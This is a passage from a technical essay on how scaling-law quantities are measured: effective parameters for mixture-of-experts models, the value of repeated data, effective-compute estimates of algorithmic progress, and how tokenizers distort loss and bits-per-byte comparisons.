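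On this account, a multiplier on N is at best part of the correction for integers and is the wrong correction for floating-point numbers. Yet Kumar and colleagues' curve also fit 140 floating-point runs well, with a γ of 2.81. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues describes floating-point training with an unchanged N and an added error term. Results for linear regression may not carry over to transformers, but the disagreement shows that a good fit is weak evidence of what rounding does inside a model.

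### Models that use only some of their parameters

Mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem at full precision. Some of their layers come in several versions, called experts, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. The smaller number is the right N for estimating compute as 6ND, and the larger one determines how much memory the model needs. Neither predicts the loss by itself, because the parameters in extra experts lower the loss, but by less than the same number of ordinary parameters would.

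Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including ordinary ones for comparison. The others had between 2 and 512 experts in each routed layer. They tried three kinds of router, one of which simply divided a token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and used the remainder. All three fitted a law of this form:

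log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N counts only the parameters that one token uses. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are very few or very many. The third term is there because experts helped less in larger models.

The effective parameter count is the size of an ordinary model with the same predicted loss. An ordinary model has one expert, for which Ê takes a fitted value, E₁. Setting the two predictions equal gives

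log N_eff = [(a + c log Ê) log N + b (log Ê − log E₁)] / (a + c log E₁)

For the best router, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and E₁ is 1.85, with logarithms to base 10. If we treat Mistral Large 4 as a model with 49 billion active parameters and 21 experts, Ê is about 20 and the effective parameter count is roughly 70 billion. That is 1.4 times the active parameters and a fifteenth of the total.

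That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and the other two routers have different constants, so the same two counts would give another answer. The formula itself is also questionable, because Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Since c is positive, the formula implies that experts become less useful as N grows and stop helping at about a trillion active parameters. But when Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) let the amount of training vary in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, they found that the advantage over ordinary models widened with scale. The earlier effective count apparently included an effect of training large models on too little text.

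### Counts that come from outside scaling laws

Statisticians had other reasons to distrust parameter counts. In classical statistics, adding parameters first improves predictions on new data and then makes them worse, because the model starts to fit noise. Many neural networks instead show "double descent", in which the error on new data falls, rises until the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again as the model grows.

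Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count the directions in which the data pin the parameters down. If a small change in some direction raises the training loss sharply, the data have determined the parameters in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, they haven't. The steepness is the curvature, λ, and the effective dimensionality is the sum over all directions of

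λ/(λ + z)

where z is a constant that decides how much curvature counts as a lot. Take a model with three parameters and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01. With z = 1 the terms are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so the model has an effective dimensionality of 1.5.

Among image-recognition networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, the wider ones had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality, and they made fewer errors on new images. Effective dimensionality therefore explained why the bigger networks did better. But its value depends partly on arbitrary choices. With z = 0.01, the same three-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of 2.5. In many networks, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten also changes the curvatures without changing any outputs.

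*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) calculates an effective parameter count for simpler methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the answers in the training data. The calculation adds up the squared weights behind each prediction, averages these sums over predictions and multiplies by the number of training examples. Suppose a method predicts the price of a house as the average price of the 10 most similar houses out of 1,000. Each weight is 1/10, so the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective count is 100, although the method has no adjustable parameters.

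They then re-examined well-known examples of double descent outside deep learning. In each case, the original experimenters had made the model bigger in one way and then switched to another that had the opposite effect, though both increased the raw parameter count. With decision trees, for example, they first grew a single tree and then averaged more and more trees, which smooths the predictions. When the three researchers plotted the error against their effective parameter count for new inputs, the second descent disappeared and the familiar U-shaped curve returned.

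Unlike a fitted m, neither definition uses the error on new data that it is supposed to explain. But they can't simply replace N in a scaling law. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times and never come close to fitting it perfectly, and a transformer's predictions aren't fixed weighted sums of training answers. In one literature, "effective parameters" refers to how much a model can learn, and in the other it refers to how much the model has fitted.

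### Repeated text

The token count D has a similar weakness, because a second reading of a page adds as much to it as a new page. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied what repetition is worth, using models with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They replace D with

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The reasoning is that each pass teaches the model a fixed proportion less than the one before. They estimated R* as 15.39, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the last.

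For four passes, R is 3, and D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × 0.177) = 3.73U. Repeating a text three times is therefore nearly as good as finding three more texts of the same length. Forty passes are equivalent to only 15.2U of fresh data, and D′ cannot exceed 16.4U however many passes are made.

Suppose Chinchilla had been trained for four passes over 350 billion unique tokens. It would still have processed 1.4 trillion tokens, but they would have been equivalent to 1.30 trillion unique ones. With Epoch AI's constants, this difference raises the predicted loss by only 0.002 nats.

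But the full formula also corrects the parameter count. If the model has more parameters than would be optimal for U distinct tokens, the excess is discounted in the same way, with a constant of 5.31 in place of 15.39. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for 350 billion tokens is 17.5 billion parameters. Chinchilla has four times as many, and the formula reduces its 70 billion parameters to an effective 58 billion. This raises the predicted loss by another 0.006 nats, three times as much as the correction to D. The total increase of about 0.4 per cent is realistic. In the team's own experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss about 0.5 per cent higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion.

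The correction to D has a plausible meaning, since a model that has already learned something from a page has less left to learn from it. The correction to N, which excludes 12 billion of Chinchilla's parameters, is much harder to interpret, because the same network would have a larger effective size if it were trained on more text. This correction more likely compensates for the fault that Videau and colleagues found in adding separate penalties for N and D.

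More recent work also casts doubt on whether R* is constant. Zhang and colleagues summarize two theoretical studies from 2025 of repeated data in linear regression. Lin and colleagues found that for a small number of passes, each one adds almost as much as fresh data, which fits the result for four passes. Yan and colleagues found that the value of repetition eventually levels off, but at a limit that rises with the size of the dataset. In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the limit is 16.4 passes regardless of dataset size.

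The limit also depends on the model. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, fitted the same formula to ordinary language models and to diffusion models, which learn to fill in words hidden at random places in a text. R* was roughly 30 for the ordinary models and 500 for the diffusion models, which have different words to fill in each time they are trained on the same text. D′ therefore measures how much a particular kind of model can still learn from a text, not how much information the text contains. A laboratory that measured R* on one kind of model and a small dataset could badly underestimate how many times it would be useful to repeat a larger dataset.

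## Effective compute and the estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers correct the compute count C in much the same way as N and D. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by a factor for better methods. If a new method needs 10²² FLOP to match an older method's result at 10²³, the factor is 10. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain, and "algorithmic progress" usually means its growth over the years.

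The gain is the ratio of two compute budgets at equal performance, so it stays the same whether we measure performance in nats, bits or percentages, and whether we count a multiply-add as one operation or two. But someone has to choose the two methods and the level of performance, and the gain may depend on both choices.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) popularized the idea. They trained a series of networks, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current interest in neural networks. They stopped training each later network when it matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. It made 22 times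 fewer passes through the photographs and used half as many operations per pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the efficiency gain depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes over the data but had reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62. If its training had stopped there, they would have reported a 30-fold gain. They also smoothed the learning-rate schedules of the later networks, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

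They then estimated how much effective compute had grown between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. By this they meant that someone who only scaled up the methods of 2012 would have needed 25 times as much compute to match the largest runs of 2018. But they had measured the 25-fold gain at AlexNet's level of accuracy and applied it to much larger runs. They called this part of their work speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, since efficiency in machine translation had improved 61-fold in three years.

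They also checked a second threshold, the accuracy of a later network called ResNet-50, and found a similar doubling time of 17 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), however, Erdil and Besiroglu show that the estimate can depend heavily on the threshold. In their data, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84 per cent, and every three weeks for 88 per cent.

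For language models, the most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They relied mainly on published results instead of retraining old models, and collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard English texts. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which N and D have multipliers that grow with the calendar:

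N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If newer models have lower losses than expected from their N and D, the fit produces positive growth rates g_N and g_D. Since C is about 6ND, the effective compute from a fixed amount of physical compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

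*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain. The comparison is apt because the multiplier also includes everything left unexplained. Ho and colleagues, for instance, say they can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

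The widely cited 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is what they call a naive extrapolation of their doubling times from 2014 to 2023. It assumes a doubling time slightly shorter than 8.4 months. Doubling every 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years, and the ends of the confidence interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. No comparison in the dataset showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so the 22,000-fold estimate implies that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

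### When the gain is a single number

Suppose that an old method has an excess loss of aC^(−γ) and a new method has a′C^(−γ′), and that the irreducible loss is the same for both. We give the old method a budget C and look for the budget C′ at which the new method matches it:

a′C′^(−γ′) = aC^(−γ)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/γ′) × C^(γ/γ′)

and the gain is therefore

C/C′ = (a/a′)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

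If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget. If the old method levels off at a higher loss, the gain becomes infinite once the new method reaches that loss, because no amount of compute lets the old method match it.

The formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that the gain from algorithmic progress is the same at every scale. With the best split between N and D, the loss depends only on the product of N_eff and D_eff, which is the physical product ND multiplied by a factor that depends on the date and not on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well. They therefore couldn't clearly determine from their data whether the gain was constant across scales.

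### Testing the exponents

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They began with ablations of a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing a single component at a time to see how much it contributed.

Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. A newer training algorithm reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text by a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function, the simple operation applied between matrix multiplications, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

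They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. The measured gain of the modern Transformer over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold, so we can't calculate total progress by multiplying the gains that each paper reports for its own invention. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that modern components work better together, so that putting one old part into a modern network hurts performance more than the part did in its original network.

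Published estimates for the untested changes are about a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, at most 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying by these factors brings the total at small scale to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

They therefore checked whether the rest appears only at larger scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, the excess losses were

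- 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM
- 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for a Transformer with the older components
- 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so a single number describes the gain between them fairly well. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so the gain over it varies with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. At the compute budgets of 2017, the estimated gain is about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) and expected it to change little with scale.

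When the exponents differ, we also have to say which method has the budget. The formula above fixes the old method's budget. If we fix the new method's instead, the gain grows as C′^(γ′/γ − 1), which is faster. With the fitted curves for the LSTM and the older Transformer, the results are:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
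| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 230 | 1,400 |

The last row uses the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using 230 times less compute, but an LSTM would need 1,400 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that budget. If the exponents were equal, the two columns would be identical.

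### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM for 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that followed the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The change to the Chinchilla rule contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else, including mixture-of-experts models, contributes 2.6. The first two steps, which depend on compute, make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

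The factor of 3.7 is an odd kind of progress, because the network is unchanged and the whole gain comes from correcting a mistake, part of which arose from leaving the output layer out of N. The figure comes from using the Chinchilla formula to compare the loss under the two rules for dividing compute. By that formula, the better rule saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but reduces the compute needed about 14-fold at Chinchilla's own budget. The calculation also assumes that developers had followed the earlier rule, and for many models nobody outside the developer knows whether they had.

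The total of 3,360 is well below 22,000, and the gap is wider when both figures cover the same period. Gundlach and colleagues' total covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. They give the same dates for the 22,000, but Ho and colleagues had calculated that figure for nine years. At a doubling time of 8.4 months, eleven years would give about 54,000.

But the reconstruction is very uncertain too. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 require extrapolating about 65,000-fold. If the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents changes by up to a quarter either way, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860.

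The LSTM's exponent might also improve with more research, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage, because it tends to be larger on long texts. Some researchers also think that exponents depend mainly on the data rather than the architecture. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's gain grew with scale over the range they covered, but they don't establish how large it is at the frontier.

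### Choosing a reference method

One could try to rescue effective compute by choosing a single reference method for good. A model's effective compute would then be the compute that the reference method needs to reach the same loss L. This is a definite number for every model whose loss the reference method can reach. From the reference method's curve, it is

C_eff = (a/(L − E))^(1/γ)

which only restates the loss, as the multiplier m did for a single model.

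The ratio between two models' effective compute also depends on the reference method. If one model has ten times the effective compute of another with the older Transformer as the reference, it has 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21, times as much with the LSTM as the reference. Both scales put the models in the same order, as Thomson's two temperature scales did with hot and cold bodies, but "ten times the effective compute" has a definite meaning only if we name the reference.

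Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference method affects the measured rate of progress. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, while their training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend among notable models. Measured against an LSTM, the gain rises roughly as the cube root of compute, so it grows by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays constant at 2. The apparent progress against the LSTM therefore comes entirely from larger compute budgets and an old reference method.

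Regnault rejected thermometers that gave two values for the same situation. The annual rate of algorithmic progress also has more than one value if we don't name a reference, but the gain of one named method over another at a stated compute budget can still have a single value.

### Bias in the historical data

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a separate problem that would remain even if all exponents were equal. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted gives every developer in a given year the same quality of methods. But some developers have better methods than others, and they probably know this when they decide how large a model to train.

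The fit underestimates progress if developers with better methods also use more data, because it attributes some of the methods' gains to the data. It overestimates progress if better methods lead developers to use less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes of the real models. When the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 between method quality and dataset size, and 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the quality of methods varies, which nobody knows.

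Controlled experiments give an exponent for data, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Their estimate of progress in data efficiency has β in the denominator, so their lower value hints that they overstate progress. Whitfill suggests as a first pass that they overstate it ninefold, but warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

A ninefold reduction in the rate is hard to believe for progress as a whole. The rate compounds, so dividing it by nine would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, and even the small Transformers that Gundlach's team trained improved on the LSTM by more than that. Part of the difference between the exponents probably arises because the historical fits generally left out the irreducible loss, which makes the fitted curve flatter. Kaplan and colleagues left it out too, and their exponent for data was 0.095. A flatter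 curve should also shrink the numerator of the fraction, so the estimated rate may not change much.

### Benchmarks, prices and catching up

The estimates of algorithmic progress so far are 1.7-fold per year for image recognition, 2.7-fold for the historical fit to language models and 2.1-fold for the reconstruction from small experiments. Estimates that use benchmarks instead of loss tend to be higher.

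Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that a model should score 50 per cent when the two are equal. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the estimate of algorithmic progress, which depends only on which models are equally capable. That estimate is about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. They describe their results as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, though almost any estimate would be consistent with such a wide range.

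*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, estimates a much higher rate of about 60-fold a year. It combines estimates of training compute with scores on a benchmark index. For each score, it tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach it and fits a line to the decline over time. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the resulting rates, with weights chosen by judgement. At some scores the rate was between 16- and 26-fold a year.

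A commenter in the forum discussion of the post thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and more of the test questions find their way into training data. "Catch-up" progress also differs from progress at the frontier. It measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls, and a developer repeating a result can train on the outputs of an earlier, larger model without counting that model's compute. A 60-fold rate of catch-up progress is compatible with a much lower rate for new methods at the frontier.

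Some of the estimates seem to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The estimate from historical losses is 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For openly available models, and after allowing for cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year, which is a halving time of about 7½ months.

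The historical estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, while the price study concerns the cost of running a finished model. A method can reduce one without changing the other, so nobody had a reason to expect the same number. Their agreement is therefore not comparable to the agreement between Pouillet's thermocouple and his alcohol thermometers.

### One index for forecasting

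Forecasters use effective compute despite these problems because they want one number that summarizes the inputs to AI. For example, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation would affect the economy, multiplies physical compute by a software efficiency that grows with research spending. The resulting effective compute determines what share of human tasks AI can do.

Epoch AI defends effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software, on practical grounds. It argues that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well, and that a single index keeps the model simple enough to solve. It acknowledges that the index leaves out the possibility that software improvements help more at some scales than at others, and the difference between inventions that reduce the compute needed for known tasks and those that make new tasks possible. It also notes that the index ignores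 data shortages and calculations that have to run in sequence.

This defence is reasonable for short-range comparisons. A tenfold change in budget alters the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by only about a factor of two, and the newer components that Gundlach's team tested seem to have changed the exponent very little. Someone comparing two recent models of similar size can therefore use one multiplier without much error.

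It is much weaker for a forecast in which research continues but compute stops growing, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or a legal limit. In a model like *GATE*, software efficiency could then go on raising effective compute for as long as research improved it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative. With A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute, the usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. The alternative is

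capability = min(A, T) × T

where better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability is stuck at T².

The same work claims that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong, which is too strong for an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. But the alternative shows how badly the historical record could mislead us. Suppose that A has always exceeded T. Anyone who estimates the quality of algorithms by dividing capability by compute will get T²/T, or T. They will report that algorithms have improved exactly as fast as compute has grown, and they may expect algorithms to keep improving after compute stops growing, although all progress would then stop.

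## How the tokenizer changes the loss

Effective compute compares training methods at equal loss, which makes sense only if the losses measure the same thing. Losses per token measure different things when two models use different tokenizers.

### Loss per token

In the earlier example, "The dog barked.", the penalties for the last three tokens were 3, 2 and 1 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Suppose another tokenizer splits "barked" into "bark" and "ed", and a second model gives each piece a probability of 1/2. The whole word then has a probability of 1/4, as it did under the first model. If the two models also give the other tokens the same probabilities, the total penalty is still 6 bits, but it is averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss is 1.5 bits per token.

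An untrained model shows the problem even more clearly. If it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, every token has a probability of 1/V and a loss of log V, whatever the text is. The loss is 8 bits per token for a vocabulary of 256 and 15.6 bits for one of 50,257. The model with the smaller vocabulary therefore looks better by loss per token, although neither model has learned anything.

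The tokenizer's effect on the loss does not distort a scaling law if every model in the study uses the same tokenizer, but it does if the vocabulary grows along with the model. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula for the number of tokens a text is split into with a given vocabulary. According to the formula, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens makes the average token about 10 per cent longer. If the model still predicts the text equally well, its loss per token also rises by about 10 per cent. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, offsetting that rise would take about 3.5 times as many parameters.

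### Bits per byte

The standard fix is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. An English letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. The part of the sentence after "The" is 12 bytes long, so both models in the example have a loss of 6/12, or 0.5, bits per byte.

The two measures are related by

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

For a given tokenizer and text, the number of tokens per byte is constant, so converting the loss from bits per token to bits per byte only changes the unit. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 2.85 bits per token would be 0.63 bits per byte if its tokenizer averaged 4.5 bytes per token.

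Many researchers concluded that bits per byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer at all. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) collects eight examples. The paper that introduced the Pile, a large collection of training text, preferred the measure for its "invariance to different tokenization schemes", and others called it "tokenizer-agnostic" or "vocab size-independent". A few researchers doubted this. The paper that introduced the Paloma benchmark says that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for differences in vocabulary.

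The tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes in a text, but it can change the total loss that researchers divide by that number.

### What an untrained model scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo gave bits per byte the test that loss per token had failed. They took models that spread their probability evenly over all tokens, which is nearly true of real networks before training if engineers choose the starting values by current methods. For such a model,

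bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the first factor falls as V grows, while the second rises. If the two changes cancelled, all untrained models would get the same score.

They built the vocabularies by byte pair encoding, the most common method. It starts with the 256 possible bytes as tokens, then repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text as a new token until the vocabulary is large enough. They built each vocabulary from 10 gigabytes of text and counted tokens in separate text of the same kind.

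| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Lowest score (bits per byte) | Score at the largest vocabulary tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Computer code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |

The largest vocabulary had about a million tokens, except for Hindi, where it had 262,000. On Chinese text, the score was still level or falling at a vocabulary of a million tokens.

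In English, the average token is 4.5 bytes long with the best vocabulary and 5.1 bytes with a vocabulary of a million tokens. The larger vocabulary therefore needs about 12 per cent fewer tokens for the same text, but each token takes 37 per cent more compute. Enlarging a vocabulary of fewer than 24,000 tokens reduces total compute, because the drop in the number of tokens outweighs the extra compute for each one.

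The low figure for Hindi probably has to do with a rule that splits text into pieces before merging starts. The rule was designed for English and separates many Hindi vowel signs from their consonants. Tokens can't cross these splits, so even with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the average token is only 4 bytes long, which is less than two Hindi characters.

The loss also depends on how the vocabulary is built. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding (BPE) that lets tokens cross spaces, can turn a common phrase into one token. With two published English tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each, one BPE and one SuperBPE, the losses of untrained models differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

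If a tokenizer cuts text into blocks of equal length, a model that gives every token equal probability has the same loss per byte whatever the block length. With blocks of k bytes there are 256^k possible tokens, so the loss is 8k bits per token, or 8 bits per byte. Byte pair encoding instead gives common strings their own tokens. With a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, the loss on the four bytes of " the", which form one token, is 14.6 bits, compared with 32 bits if they were encoded byte by byte. The loss on a rare four-letter string that needs four tokens is 58 bits. Giving every token equal probability therefore strongly favours common text over rare text.

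### Why no metric can be fully neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that one might want in a metric:

- *Only the truth scores best.* With a fixed tokenizer, a model whose probabilities match those of the source of the text gets a better expected score than a model with any other predictions.
- *Same predictions, same score.* If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
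- *Untrained models tie.* Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

They prove that no metric has all three. The proof uses two tokenizers, A and B, whose untrained models give different probabilities to some texts. A's untrained model generates a large amount of text at random. This text is mostly gibberish, but the model's probabilities for it are exactly right.

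A third model could use tokenizer A but give every text the same probability as B's untrained model does. This is possible because any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each token of A given the tokens before it. On the generated text, A's untrained model scores better than the third model, because only the probabilities that generated the text get the best score. The third model scores the same as B's untrained model, because the two make the same predictions. So A's untrained model scores better than B's.

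In the proof, the copy can be any model, including one that no practical network could match. The formal version also adjusts the untrained models slightly so that their probabilities for texts of a given length add up to 1. The table shows that bits per byte treats untrained models unequally even on ordinary English, although another metric might conceivably do so only on gibberish.

When models use different tokenizers, their losses per token can differ even if their predictions are identical, and untrained models can also get different losses. Bits per byte fixes only the first problem. One could subtract each untrained model's score from the trained model's, so that untrained models all get the same score, but then two models with identical predictions can get different scores.

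### Is the tokenizer's head start real?

A defender of bits per byte can reply that untrained models shouldn't get the same score. A tokenizer fitted to 10 gigabytes of English has learned which strings are common. A uniform model over its tokens needs 3.24 bits per byte for new English text, compared with 8 for a uniform model over single bytes, so it would compress that text into a smaller file. Schaeffer and Koyejo largely agree, since they write that the tokenizer and model together have learned something, even though the model itself has learned nothing.

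The reply is convincing if the question is how well the whole system predicts text, because a language model always has some way of dividing text into units, and the network and tokenizer make the predictions together. But if the question is how much the network learned in training, bits per byte also includes the effect of the tokenizer, which was fixed before training began.

The head start is also a poor guide to scores after training. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 320 models with several tokenizers at compute budgets up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The starting scores come from the formula for untrained models, and the last two columns give the best trained score at the stated budget.

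| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Untrained (bits per byte) | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 148,000 | 1.01 | 17.0 | 1.268 | 0.903 |
| Byte pair encoding | 128,000 | 4.57 | 3.7 | 1.064 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 200,000 | 6.16 | 2.9 | 1.068 | 0.858 |

SuperBPE starts training with a loss 0.85 bits per byte lower than ordinary byte pair encoding and finishes 0.01 higher. The character models start 13 bits per byte higher than ordinary byte pair encoding and finish within 0.06 of it. Training removes nearly all of the initial difference and can reverse the order.

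The remaining gaps are small but not trivial. Doubling the compute from 10²¹ FLOP lowered the score for byte pair encoding by 0.018, so a gap of 0.01 is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute. The cause of such a gap is an open question, but the 0.85-bit advantage can't explain it, because that difference is in the opposite direction.

Bytes themselves are partly a convention. A Russian letter usually takes two bytes and a Hindi character three. Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a dummy byte after every real byte in English text, and the best score fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte with no new information in the text. Hindi models scored 0.337 with the same compute, but a Hindi translation is about 2.6 times as long in bytes as the English original, so the total loss in bits on equivalent sentences is much more similar. The loss in bits on a whole text doesn't depend on the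 unit of length, and bits per byte is reliable for comparing models on the same text in the same encoding.

### Subtracting the word frequencies

Another proposed repair measures how much better a model does than a very simple one. A unigram model ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, divided a model's probability for each token by the token's frequency. Tao and colleagues turned the idea into a loss for use in scaling laws. This unigram-normalized loss is

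the model's loss per token − the unigram model's loss per token.

It is negative for any model that gains from the context, and lower is better.

Roh and colleagues argued that the result doesn't depend on vocabulary size. Suppose we replace each "dog" in a text with "dog1" or "dog2", chosen at random with equal probability. The best available probability for the right word halves, but so does the word's frequency, so the ratio of the two stays the same. This is correct, but it covers only changes that keep the number of tokens the same, and a new tokenizer for a language model usually splits the text in different places. Their experiments don't cover that case either, because they removed rare words from a vocabulary of whole words and didn't split words into pieces.

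Schaeffer and Koyejo show what happens in that case by rewriting the loss as

bytes per token × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte).

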